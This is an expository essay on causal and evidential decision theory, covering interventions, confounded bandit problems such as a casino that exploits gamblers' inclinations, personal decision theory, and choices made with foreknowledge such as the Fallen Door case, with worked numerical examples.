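Heckerman and Shachter's definition excludes the harmful spasm because it affects the payoff directly as well as through the act. It also excludes the harmless spasm, because an intervention must be something the person can choose. Stern similarly requires the subject to believe that the intention she forms by deliberating is one of the causes of her act that the model leaves out. Both answers remove the counterexample, but they rely on a prior idea of what choosing is, which the causal graph does not provide.

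### Uncertain chances

Another of Schwarz's objections applies even when the agent is sure that its decision is an intervention. Stern illustrates the point with two weather forecasters. The first gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, and the second gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally should start with a 60% probability of bad air. If this person then sees rain in New Orleans, they should trust the first forecaster more and raise their probability of bad air to about 67%. The rain is evidence about which forecaster is right, even though it does not affect the air in Shanghai.

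A decision can be evidence in the same way. Schwarz supposes that an agent deciding whether to smoke gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, the agent has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Smoking has no effect on cancer, and the intervention and the cancer are independent on each hypothesis. Before the agent learns what it will do, the probability of cancer is 0.5. Given the intervention, the hypothesis with the higher chances has probability 0.9, so the probability of cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

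Conditioning on the intervention thus treats a correlation that the agent cannot exploit as a reason not to smoke, which is what CDT was supposed to prevent. The causal Markov condition holds for the chances under each hypothesis but fails for the agent's own probabilities, which are a mixture of the chances under the two hypotheses.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern looks for a way to save Meek and Glymour's idea. If every hypothesis gives the intervention the same chance, the decision is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. In Schwarz's example, setting the chance of intervening to 0.5 on both hypotheses would leave the probability of cancer at 0.5. Stern considers two principles that would secure this for genuine choices:

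- *Chance transparency*: the agent is certain of the chance that it will choose each option.
- *Chance indifference*: every option has the same chance.

Both principles are demanding, because somebody with a strong habit may be more likely to choose one option than another and may not know how much more likely. Stern does not insist that either principle is true. He writes that if chance indifference is false, that could start a new argument against CDT's advice from within the interventionist approach.

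### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) avoids the problem without restricting the chances of choices. It puts causal hypotheses, each a graph with a distribution of chances, in the place of Lewis's dependency hypotheses K. An agent who entertains two graphs, with two distributions for each, has four such hypotheses. The formula becomes:

- U(a) = the sum over all K of Pr(K) × V(do(a) & K)

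As in Lewis's formula, the weights do not depend on what a decision would reveal about K. In Schwarz's example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not the agent intervenes to smoke.

The same formula applies when an agent does not know which way an arrow in the causal graph points. Analysts usually assume one causal structure and estimate effects within it. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) instead applies a similar average, known as Bayesian model averaging, to practical decisions such as whether to expand a training programme.

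Suppose that 60% of people with training have jobs, compared with 40% of people without it. There is a 60% chance that training causes the difference and a 40% chance that employers train the people they have hired. A job is worth 100 units and training costs 15. If training causes the difference, each place on the programme yields a net benefit of 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5. If having a job leads to training, each place loses 15. An analyst who assumed the more probable structure would expand the programme, but averaging over both structures gives 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 15 = −3, which favours not expanding it. If training cost only 10, the average would be +2, and both methods would favour expansion. The 2025 paper analyses when uncertainty about structure matters in this way, which depends on how much the estimated effects differ and how sensitive the decision is to them.

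Schwarz accepts Stern's average but calls the theory "doubly causal" because it separates the causal hypotheses and also replaces each act with an intervention. Schwarz argues that separating the hypotheses is enough in Newcomb's problem. We can use two causal models with the same graph, one in which the forecast is certain to be one-boxing and one in which it is certain to be two-boxing. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each model, even if we condition on the ordinary act. We then don't need interventions, so it doesn't matter whether they are available or whether spasms count.

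Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful in decision theory but interventions are redundant. Without interventions, the theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

That conclusion depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. If the agent has separate hypotheses for having the gene and not having it, conditioning on smoking within each one doesn't change the probability of cancer. If a single hypothesis gives only the chance of having the gene, smoking is still evidence of the gene, and we need do(smoke) to remove the correlation. Stern prefers hypotheses with only a few variables because people can actually use them, and with these hypotheses the intervention makes a difference. Intervening also gives a result when an act has probability zero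 on some hypothesis, where Schwarz's conditional expectation would be undefined.

### Reading causal order off time order

All these methods need a causal graph, and modellers often use time order to decide which way its arrows point. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast comes before the act, which seems a good reason not to draw an arrow from the act to the forecast.

*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022) argues that this can go wrong. The paper distinguishes temporal CDT, which understands causation as physical processes ordered in time, from structural CDT, which understands it as constraints on the sources of variation in a system. It describes how an adversary can trick an agent that follows temporal CDT into choosing badly in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It then proposes an axiom for orienting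 the arrows that takes the agent's perspective into account. With this axiom, structural CDT avoids the trap and outperforms temporal CDT in several standard decision problems.

A repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows how the two approaches could lead to different choices. Suppose that an agent sometimes uses a random number generator to choose, so that it can learn what each option pays. If the predictor cannot foresee the random numbers, the agent will find that two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average in those rounds. If the predictor has a copy of the generator and is still right 99% of the time, the agent will find that one-boxing earns $979,000 more on average. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses in both versions, so an agent that relied on time order alone would draw the same graph for both and always take both boxes.

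A two-boxer can accept the records and still reject an arrow from the act to the forecast. The generator is a common cause of both, and a graph with that common cause explains the records equally well. A two-boxer also will not agree that higher winnings show one-boxing was the better choice. The repeated game is a bigger problem for someone who thinks a causal graph should predict what an agent will find when it tries each option at random. On that view, time order is only a guide to the arrows, and the records can override it.

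## Using the agent's own inclination as evidence

An agent that treats its decision as an intervention learns nothing about its disposition from the decision itself. But it may notice, before it decides, which act it is about to do, and this is evidence about whatever inclines it that way. Suppose the agent is about to do a′ and is wondering about a. It needs to know how a would turn out, on average, for those who are about to do a′:

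- E[Y_a | A=a′] = the sum over all contexts u of Pr(u | A=a′) × Y_a(u)

Abduction, action and prediction give E[Y_a | A=a′], the expected result of act a for an agent inclined towards a′. Abduction uses the inclination as evidence to update the probabilities of the contexts. Action then sets the act to a, and prediction averages the result over the contexts, using the updated probabilities. If a and a′ are the same act, consistency reduces the quantity to E[Y | A=a′], the average result for people who follow their inclination.

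An agent's inclination can be evidence about its payoff without changing which act it should choose. In the running Newcomb model, an agent that notices it is about to one-box should expect $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing. For an agent about to two-box, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every context, so CDT recommends it whatever the inclination. The inclination can change CDT's advice only if the hidden factors behind it also affect which act is better.

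### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), imagine a casino that exploits its customers in this way. It has two slot machines, whose lights may or may not be blinking, and half the gamblers are drunk. Drink and lights together determine which machine a gambler goes for, though the gamblers don't know this. The machines can detect whether a gambler is drunk, and they adjust their payout rates accordingly. The four cases are equally common:

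| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time, whichever machine they play. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, and inspectors test this by sending gamblers to machines at random. Machine 1 then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time and machine 2 does the same, so the casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

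Neither set of figures is a reason to prefer one machine. But a gambler who is about to play machine 1 must be in the first or last row, where machine 1 pays 15% on average and machine 2 pays (50 + 40) / 2 = 45%. For a gambler about to play machine 2, these averages are reversed. Every gambler should therefore play the machine they were not going to play, which will win 45% of the time.

The gambler does not need to know why he is drawn to a machine. He learns more from his inclination than he would from either of its causes alone. If he knew only whether he was drunk, both machines would still pay out 30% of the time. If he knew only whether the lights were blinking, he could pick the better machine and win 35% of the time.

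In a second version of the casino, the ordinary figures do favour a machine, but they disagree about which:

| | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers who choose the machine themselves | 40% | 15% |
| Gamblers whom inspectors assign at random | 35% | 37.5% |
| Gamblers inclined to play machine 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Gamblers inclined to play machine 2 | 30% | 15% |

EDT, which conditions on the act alone, favours machine 1, and a gambler who always plays it wins 35% of the time. CDT without evidence about the inclination favours machine 2, and a gambler who always plays that machine wins 37.5% of the time. A gambler who plays against their inclination wins (60 + 30) / 2 = 45% of the time.

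### Making the quantity measurable

With two machines, ordinary data are enough to work out the missing figure. In the first casino, half the gamblers are inclined towards each machine, so the 30% that machine 1 pays in the inspectors' trial is the average of the 15% it pays those inclined to play it and the unknown rate x it pays everyone else. Solving 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × x = 30% gives x = 45%. With three machines, there would be two unknown rates for each machine and still only one equation.

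A direct experiment seems impossible. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, point out that the evidence and the action in a counterfactual can contradict each other, in which case no experiment can reproduce both. If a gambler played machine 1, for example, nobody can make him play machine 2 on that same occasion.

The way round this is to catch the inclination before it becomes an act. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the intended act its own variable, A′, which takes over the old equation for A. The act itself gets a new equation, which may depend on A′:

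- A′ := machine 1 or machine 2, depending on drink and lights
- A := whatever the chosen rule prescribes for someone with inclination A′
- Y := win or lose, depending on A, drink, lights and chance

An experimenter stops each gambler just before he plays, writes down which machine he was going to use, and then assigns him a machine at random. Among gamblers who were about to play machine 1 but were assigned machine 2, the average payout estimates E[Y_2 | A=1]. After enough trials, the experimenter can stop randomising and give each gambler the machine that has done best for people with his inclination. The method assumes that stopping the gamblers changes neither their inclinations nor the payouts.

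Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays each, using Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that plays an option more often the more likely it seems to be the best. They measured *regret*, the expected number of wins lost compared with always playing the better machine. In the first casino, the algorithm had an average regret of about 150 when it ignored inclinations, as expected from winning 30% of 1,000 plays instead of 45%. Recording the inclination reduced the regret to about 11. A version that also started with data on ordinary gamblers, which show how often people win when they follow their inclination, had a regret of about 1.

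Once somebody has recorded A′, the calculation doesn't require counterfactuals. The inclination comes before the act and the act cannot affect it, so E[Y_a | A=a′] in the original model equals E[Y | do(a), A′=a′] in the enlarged one. An agent that follows CDT and knows its inclination maximises this quantity. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best rule using the inclination is never worse than the best rule without it, because a rule can always ignore the inclination. They also argue that an intended act differs from ordinary background information, such as a patient's age, because a standard randomised trial overrides the intention and leaves no record of it. That is a good reason to design trials differently, but not a reason to adopt a different decision theory.

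### Reversing a reversal

A gambler who has learned the rule is drawn to machine 1, remembers that he should do the opposite, and is about to play machine 2. Should he reverse again?

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee allow for changes of mind during deliberation but count only the final intention, just before the experimenter steps in. Counting the final intention works for gamblers who have never heard of the rule, because their final intentions still come from drink and lights. Once a gambler applies the rule, his final intention has a different source, and the measured payout rates no longer apply to it. He should instead use his first inclination, from before he thought about the rule, as evidence, so he should reverse once and stop. If he can no longer tell what that inclination was, his chance of winning is back to 30% on either machine.

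The same problem could affect a whole population. For example, the figures for doctors who act against their first instinct come from doctors with a particular training. If a new course changed those instincts, researchers would have to collect the figures again.

### Sending different values to different mechanisms

An ordinary intervention do(x) sets X to x in every equation in which X appears. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study *counterfactual actions*, which may set X to different values in different equations for the same person.

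In one example, a patient reports his state of health to both a physician and an AI tool, and their assessments influence his treatment. A reporting interface could give the physician a description of his present condition and give the AI tool a description of how healthy he would be if he took up regular exercise. The outcome would then follow from the physician's assessment based on the first report and the tool's assessment based on the second, with everything else about the patient unchanged.

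Not every such combination is possible. Suppose the physician sees only the tool's score and not the report. The physician's assessment under the first report then requires the tool to score that report. If the action also requires the tool's score under the second report, the tool must produce two different scores for one patient on one occasion. Under the criterion that Park and Lee take from Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), an experimenter who can control every relevant input can carry out a combination exactly when no mechanism has to run on conflicting inputs. Controlling an input also requires a physical interface at that point, which an arrow in a causal graph does not guarantee.

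The best counterfactual action is at least as good as the best ordinary intervention, because a counterfactual action can send the same value to every equation that uses the variable. Park and Lee give an example where the difference is large. W affects the reward both directly and through a chain, W → Z → X → reward, and a hidden factor H affects both Z and the reward. Setting W to 0, its best constant value, succeeds 23.7% of the time. Sending 0 to the equation for the reward and 1 to the equation for Z succeeds 88.5% of the time.

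The agent can get most of that gain without a counterfactual action if it can also set X. The ordinary intervention that sets W to 0 and X to 1 succeeds 82% of the time. The remaining 6.5 percentage points come from making X depend on H. When the reward's equation receives W = 0, the agent succeeds, apart from some noise, if X differs from H. Sending 1 to Z makes X tend to take the opposite value to H in each case, whereas a constant X can at best differ from H most of the time.

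Counterfactual actions do not use the agent's inclination as evidence, because the experimenter picks the two reports before seeing what the patient would naturally have said. But the last part of the gain has the same source as in the casino. Both methods keep a mechanism that responds to a hidden factor, and overriding the mechanism would remove that response.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known case in which an inclination is evidence of something bad is the smoking lesion problem. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, and in the usual version smoking itself is harmless. Somebody who enjoys smoking, but cares much more about avoiding cancer, has to decide whether to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often, so EDT appears to imply that this person shouldn't smoke. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, almost everyone agrees that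 this conclusion is wrong.

The standard defence of EDT, known as the "tickle" defence, relies on the agent's inclinations. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits it to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge (the tickle), and an agent can notice the urge before acting on it.

Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of people with the lesion feel the urge to smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Cancer affects 50% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. If people smoke exactly when they feel the urge, 42% of smokers get cancer, compared with 18% of non-smokers. But someone who has noticed the urge has a 42% risk before deciding whether to smoke. If the lesion influences smoking only through the urge, deciding to smoke is no further evidence of the lesion,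 so EDT and CDT both recommend smoking.

The defence fails if the lesion also influences the decision in a way the agent cannot notice. The lesion case also differs from the casino, where the better machine depends on the agent's inclination. The urge raises the estimated risk of cancer by the same amount for both acts, so it does not change which act CDT recommends.

### Personal decision theory

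Sjölander uses a more general version of the smoking lesion, in which people may differ in how much they enjoy smoking, and smoking may cause cancer in some of them. In this framework, an *agent* is one setting of all the model's error terms, or a context u. The distribution over contexts describes a population, so drawing a context at random means drawing a person from that population.

Writers on decision theory often call probabilities "subjective" without separating them formally from the facts. Sjölander therefore adds two variables to the SCM. One records which decision theory the agent follows. The other, M, contains the agent's own model of the situation, which may be wrong and which helps to determine the act. The theories then differ in which of M's estimates the agent maximises:

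- EDT: the average utility of people who do a, E[U | A=a].
- CDT: the average utility if everybody did a, E[U_a].
- Personal decision theory (PDT), which is Sjölander's proposal: the agent's own utility if it did a, U_a(u).

Under these definitions, an agent that follows EDT or CDT acts only on its estimates, so an urge that does not enter those estimates does not affect its choice. The lesion can therefore influence smoking directly only if some people follow neither theory.

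To compare the theories, Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker who could get everyone to adopt one of them, perhaps through education. A theory's score is the average utility that would result. The comparison needs two assumptions:

- *Correct models*: whichever theory agents follow, the estimates that it tells them to use are correct.
- *No side effects*: adopting a theory affects utility only through the act. This would fail if, say, CDT made people unhappily introspective.

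Sjölander proves three theorems:

- With correct models, all EDT agents do the same act as one another, and so do all CDT agents, because population averages are the same for everyone.
- With both assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as any theory that makes everyone do the same act. It therefore scores at least as well as EDT.
- With both assumptions, PDT scores at least as well as any theory whatsoever.

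The third proof is that PDT picks the act with the highest U_a(u) in each context, so no other theory can do better in any context or, therefore, on average.

To see how PDT can beat CDT, suppose that utility is either 1 or 0, and that 60% of the population would get 1 only if they smoked and the other 40% only if they did not. Under CDT everybody smokes, because the expected utility of smoking is 0.6 and that of not smoking is 0.4, so the average utility is 0.6. Under PDT each person does what suits them, and the average is 1. In Newcomb's problem a PDT agent takes both boxes, but PDT is not guaranteed to be optimal there, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory, which would violate the second assumption.

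### How much the optimality theorem shows

Sjölander points out that an agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what it would get from each act. The theorem compares such an agent with one that knows only population averages. The first agent unsurprisingly does better, and the reason has more to do with information than with decision theory.

The two optimality results, for inclinations and for PDT, are special cases of one inequality. Let e be any evidence that the act cannot affect. Then:

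- the average over e of [the highest value of E[U_a | e] for any a] ≥ the highest value of E[U_a] for any a

An agent that knows e can choose a different act for each e, or the same act every time if that is best. If e is the inclination, this is the theorem of Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee. If e is the entire context, it is the comparison between PDT and CDT. In the first casino, a gambler who follows CDT with different amounts of evidence would win at these rates:

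| What the gambler knows | Highest win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Whether the lights are blinking | 35% |
| His inclination | 45% |
| Whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking | 45% |
| The whole context, including whether each machine would pay | Between 45% and 60% |

The last row is a range because it depends on how often both machines would have paid on the same play, which is a cross-world quantity. If the worse machine pays only when the better one would have paid too, knowing the whole context doesn't raise the gambler's win rate above 45%. If the machines would never both pay on the same play, the gambler can win 60% of the time. If their payouts are independent, the gambler can win 53.5% of the time. No experiment can distinguish these cases if a gambler can play only one machine at a time.

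PDT's advantage in the smoking example has the same weakness. A trial would find an average utility of 0.6 when everyone smokes and 0.4 when nobody does. The same results could come from a population in which 40% have high utility either way, 20% have it only if they smoke, and 40% never have it. Smoking would then harm no one, and PDT and CDT would both score 0.6. Sjölander gets PDT's score of 1 by stipulating that smoking changes everyone's utility.

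CDT may not be restricted to population averages. Sjölander suspects that some authors have meant an individual's own utility all along, but reports finding no clear statement of this. Lewis comes close, because his dependency hypotheses are about how outcomes depend on what *this* agent does now, and he weights them by the agent's own probabilities. Huttegger likewise describes all forms of CDT as using probabilities that capture the agent's beliefs about causal structure. On this reading, an agent following CDT should use everything it knows about itself. If it knows its whole context u, then E[U_a | u] is U_a(u), and CDT and PDT recommend the same action.

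Sjölander also argues that EDT and CDT coincide for an individual agent, because consistency makes the result of an act the same whether the agent chose it or somebody imposed it. This holds for the act the agent performs. Any other act has probability zero given the agent's context, so the conditional expectation that EDT needs is undefined, while the SCM still gives U_a(u).

The distinction between personal and population models is more useful when agents know something about themselves but not everything. Suppose everyone in the smoking example has a hunch about whether smoking suits them, and these hunches are right 55% of the time for both kinds of people. If everyone simply acted on their hunches, the average utility would be 0.55, less than the 0.6 they would get if everyone smoked. An agent that has a hunch that smoking is bad for it, and treats that hunch as evidence, will raise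 its probability that smoking is bad for it from 40% to only about 45%, and will smoke anyway. If hunches were right 80% of the time, the same hunch would raise the probability to about 73%. Agents would then have good reason to follow their hunches, and the average utility would be 0.8.

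## Deciding with evidence about the outcome

An urge or a hunch comes before the act, so an agent gets the same answer whether it updates on that evidence before or after intervening. The order matters when the evidence concerns something the act can affect. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern calls a choice *exotic* when the agent already has evidence about its outcome. In the philosophical literature, this evidence usually comes from crystal balls, oracles or time travel.

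Let Z be the variable that the evidence is about, and z the value that the agent has learned. There are at least three ways to calculate how probable a result y would be if the agent did a:

- Hitchcock's rule: Pr(Y_a = y | Z_a = z). Set the act, then keep only the contexts in which Z equals z after the intervention.
- The SCM counterfactual: Pr(Y_a = y | Z = z). Keep only the contexts in which Z equals z without any intervention, then set the act.
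- Stern's rule: Pr(Y_a,z = y). Set both the act and Z, and keep every context.

In ordinary choices all three methods agree, because Stern uses his rule only for exotic evidence and otherwise conditions in the usual way.

### Fallen Door

The clearest case is Fallen Door, which Stern credits to the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will roll a 1,000-sided die to choose which of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood to rob. He will break down the door if he needs to and steal everything he can. Your infallible crystal ball shows that your front door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself now, which would hurt your foot a little and would not deter the burglar. Should you kick it down?

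In an SCM of this case, the exogenous variables are your disposition to kick and the roll of the die. The door falls if you kick it or if the burglar picks your house. If, before you looked into the ball, you were 50% likely to kick, there are 2,000 equally likely contexts, one for each combination of disposition and house, and the burglar robs you in two of them.

- Under Hitchcock's rule, setting the act to kicking brings the door down in all 2,000 contexts, so the probability of burglary is 2/2,000, or 1/1,000. Setting it to not kicking brings the door down only in the two contexts where the burglar comes, so the probability is 1.
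- Under Stern's rule, we set the act and also force the door to be down. All 2,000 contexts remain, and the probability is 1/1,000 whether or not you kick.
- For the SCM counterfactual, we start with the contexts in which the door actually falls. There are 1,001 of these: 1,000 in which you kick, and one in which you don't but the burglar comes. Two of them include a burglary, so the probability is about 0.2%. Your kick has no effect on the die, so this figure is the same for both acts.

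Suppose a burglary would cost you $10,000 and the pain of kicking is as bad as losing $10. We can ignore the price of the door.

| | Burglary if you kick | Burglary if you don't | Expected loss if you kick | Expected loss if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's rule | 0.1% | 100% | $20 | $10,000 |
| Stern's rule | 0.1% | 0.1% | $20 | $10 |
| SCM counterfactual | 0.2% | 0.2% | $30 | $20 |

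Only Hitchcock's rule favours kicking. A causal decision theorist can't accept that advice, because you have no influence over which house the burglar picks. EDT gives the same figures as Hitchcock's rule here, even though Hitchcock's rule treats the kick as an intervention. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, uses cases like this against Meek and Glymour's claim that EDT and CDT differ only about the causal facts of choosing. Two people can agree that the kick is an intervention, and about every arrow in the graph, but still disagree about whether to kick. Stern doesn't say who would be right, but he thinks it may make sense to break the door so that you, not the burglar, are the reason it is down.

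The SCM counterfactual favours not kicking, but it has two odd features. First, its probability of burglary depends on how likely you were to kick. If that likelihood was 1% instead of 50%, the probability of burglary is about 9%, and if you were certain not to kick, it is 100%. Second, setting the act to not kicking leaves the door standing in 999 of the 1,001 contexts, so the calculation evaluates not kicking mostly using cases where the door is still up, even though you know from the ball that it will be down.

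*Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables* (Pearl 2015) compares the same two orders of calculation outside decision theory. In its example, education affects skill, and skill alone determines salary. To add some numbers, suppose education and talent each contribute one point of skill, half of all people have each, independently, and each point of skill adds $10,000 to a person's salary. If we first give everybody an education, or nobody, and then look at the people who end up with one point, they earn $10,000 either way, so education seems to make no difference. If we instead start with the people who now have one point, half of them are educated and half are talented. If we then set their education, they would earn $15,000 on average with it and $5,000 without it.

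Pearl thinks researchers normally ask the second question. He has never seen the first posed as a research question, and treats it as a mathematical aid for answering others. That counts against Hitchcock's rule as a measure of what an act does for a particular agent. But the researcher doesn't expect people's skill to stay at the same level when their education changes, whereas you do expect the door to be down.

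### How a common effect creates a correlation

Learning the value of a collider, a common effect of two variables, usually creates a correlation between its causes, even if they were independent before. Stern's introductory example is Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Suppose each meal has a 10% chance of being contaminated, and she gets food poisoning if either one is. Before she falls ill, she can learn nothing about dinner from news about lunch. Once she is ill, the probability that lunch was contaminated rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, and the same is true of dinner. If she then finds out that lunch was fine, she can be certain that dinner was contaminated.

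The fallen door is also a collider, since both the kick and the burglar can bring it down. Once you know that it will fall, kicking it yourself explains the fall and so is evidence against a burglary, though it doesn't prevent one.

Stern gives a real example from medicine. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke have a lower death rate than those whose mothers don't. This is because smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and some of the other causes are more dangerous. If an oracle told a pregnant woman that her baby would have a low birth weight, taking up smoking would be evidence that the more dangerous causes were absent, but that would be a terrible reason to smoke.

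Colliders can also create Newcomb problems without any information from the future. In a case that Stern believes to be the first of its kind, Muggsy knows that he is short. On his planet, one gene causes shortness and a tendency to smoke, while another causes shortness and lung cancer. Smoking does not cause cancer, but Muggsy would dislike it. Suppose that each gene is independently present in half the population, that people are short if they have at least one of them, and that 80% of people with the smoking gene smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Among short people, 56% of smokers have the cancer gene, compared with 83% of non-smokers. EDT therefore gives Muggsy a reason to smoke. If he treats his decision as an intervention, his probability of having the cancer gene is 67% whether or not he smokes, so it gives him no reason to smoke.

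The intervention is enough to protect Muggsy because smoking does not affect his height. In Fallen Door, the act itself affects the collider, so conditioning on the collider can correlate even a perfectly free intervention with the burglar's die.

### The two lung tests

Stern compares two cases in which an oracle reveals the result of a future medical test. In both, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. You would enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer. The second case adds a gene that tends to blacken the lungs while making them less susceptible to cancer.

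For a numerical version, suppose that smoking always blackens the lungs, and that something else blackens them in 10% of people. In the first case, this other cause has no further effect, and half of those with black lungs get cancer. In the second case, the other cause is the gene, which lowers the risk for people with black lungs from 50% to 10%. Nobody with clear lungs gets cancer, and you were 50% likely to smoke. The risks of cancer are:

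| | First test: smoke | First test: abstain | Second test: smoke | Second test: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's rule | 50% | 50% | 46% | 10% |
| Stern's rule | 50% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| SCM counterfactual | 50% | 9% | 43% | 2% |

In the first case, Hitchcock's rule gives the answer that Stern finds intuitive. Black lungs are a step on the only path from smoking to cancer, so once you know their state, smoking is no further evidence about cancer, and you may as well smoke. Stern reports that Hitchcock insists on conditioning after the intervention. If you condition first, you account for what would happen to your lungs without an intervention, but not for the fact that they will blacken whatever you choose.

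In the second case, the same rule gives you a reason to abstain. The lungs are now a collider between smoking and the gene. If you don't smoke and your lungs still blacken, you must have the gene, which is protective. Stern considers this reason spurious, because abstaining would not give you the gene.

That verdict depends on treating the state of your lungs as settled. In this story, smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and the SCM counterfactual gives it a larger effect than Hitchcock's rule does. Fallen Door is better evidence against Hitchcock's rule because kicking has no influence on burglary.

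### Setting the evidence by intervention

Stern's solution is to update on an intervention that brings the evidence about, instead of on the evidence itself. For the second lung test, this means adding a node that blackens the lungs regardless of smoking and genes, and conditioning on that node. The node has no causes in the model, so it can't be a collider between the act and anything else, and learning its value creates no correlation.

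The drawback is that you update on something you haven't learned. The ball showed only that the door will be down, not that it will be down for reasons unconnected with your kick. The standard Bayesian rule is to condition on what you have learned, and Stern admits that departing from it may be the start of a new argument against CDT.

Stern defends the departure with a different conception of choice. Interventionists hold that a genuine choice must be causally independent of the factors under consideration. Stern adds that it must be *evidentially* independent of everything about which the agent has evidence. He finds a similar idea in a 1929 paper by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that our present choices are irrelevant to the past for us as we make them, although other people can treat them as signs of it. Stern extends this to any part of the future that the agent regards as settled.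 He thinks you should deliberate as if the door will fall for independent reasons, but he doesn't claim that you should really believe it.

An intervention is independent of everything that is not its effect, whether or not the agent knows about it. The evidential requirement does depend on what the agent knows, so Stern cuts the link between the kick and the door only after you have learned about the door from the ball. Stern needs both requirements because, with only the evidential one, someone who knows nothing about their genes could treat smoking as evidence of a bad gene, which is what CDT set out to avoid.

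His rule is clearly right for one kind of ordinary case. Suppose a doctor tells you that your lungs are *already* black and will stay black, but your statistical model includes only their future state, as an effect of smoking. You know about that future state for reasons that have nothing to do with your choice, so intervening on it in the model represents your evidence correctly. Conditioning on it would give you a misleading reason not to smoke.

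With a crystal ball, cutting the link can discard evidence you need. Stern notes that his rule may give counterintuitive verdicts when it breaks a dependence between the evidence and background circumstances that matter to the act's effects. Suppose we add an option to Fallen Door: for $100, you can move your valuables to a safe place. Under Stern's rule, the probability of burglary is still 1/1,000, so you should do nothing and accept an expected loss of $10. But if you have firmly decided not to kick, only the burglar could bring the door down, so you should pay the $100. If kicking were impossible, the fallen door would be ordinary evidence and Stern would agree that you should pay. Having the option to kick doesn't seem to make your valuables any safer. The SCM counterfactual gives the right answer here because the probability of burglary rises to 1 as you rule out kicking.

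### Evidence that leaves several outcomes open

An intervention sets a variable to a single value, but exotic evidence may only exclude some values. You might learn that your lungs will blacken but not how badly. Stern suggests replacing the intervention with a weaker *manipulation*, an outside cause that gives clear lungs probability zero but still lets smoking affect how black they become. This avoids the collider problem, but many manipulations fit the description.

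The choice of manipulation can change the advice, as in a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent knows from historical records that the Library of Alexandria burned down. She can use a time machine to send fire engines there just before the fire, or to go back and steal a single volume. Egan thinks she should steal the volume, and he offers such cases as counterexamples to CDT.

Suppose the fire engines have a 90% chance of saving the whole collection, worth 1,000, and otherwise save nothing. The theft has a 50% chance of saving one volume, worth 10. Without the records, the engines are worth 900 and the theft 5. Hitchcock's rule excludes the outcome where everything survives, so the engines are worth 0 and the theft is better. A manipulation that moves the engines' 90% probability to "nothing survives" gives the same result. But one that moves it to "one volume survives" makes the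 engines worth 9, so they are better than the theft.

Both manipulations respect the causal graph, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Stern and Stephan Hartmann have been working on a rule that selects the distribution closest to the old one among those that match the evidence and leave the probabilities of the evidence variable's causes unchanged.

### Crystal balls and the meaning of causation

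Lewis offered little guidance for agents who learn about outcomes from a crystal ball. He called such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and in his 1982 letter to Rabinowicz he wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct applies to them. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Lewis could not easily set them aside. In his work on chance, Lewis held that our confidence in an outcome should normally match its known chance, but not when we have direct news of the outcome. Someone who knows that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses should not remain 50% confident of heads on each toss.

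Price imagines a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for a correct guess of heads and $50 for a correct guess of tails. A reliable informant adds that whenever you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Based on the coin's 50% chance, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Based on the informant's news, the values are $1 and $49.50, so Lewis's view of evidence favours tails. If you may also decline to bet, the news concerns only what happens if you bet, and Lewis's formula doesn't let an act count as evidence about the state of the world. Price concludes that CDT would then go back to the 50% chance and recommend heads. It would be strange if being allowed to refuse free money reversed the choice between heads and tails.

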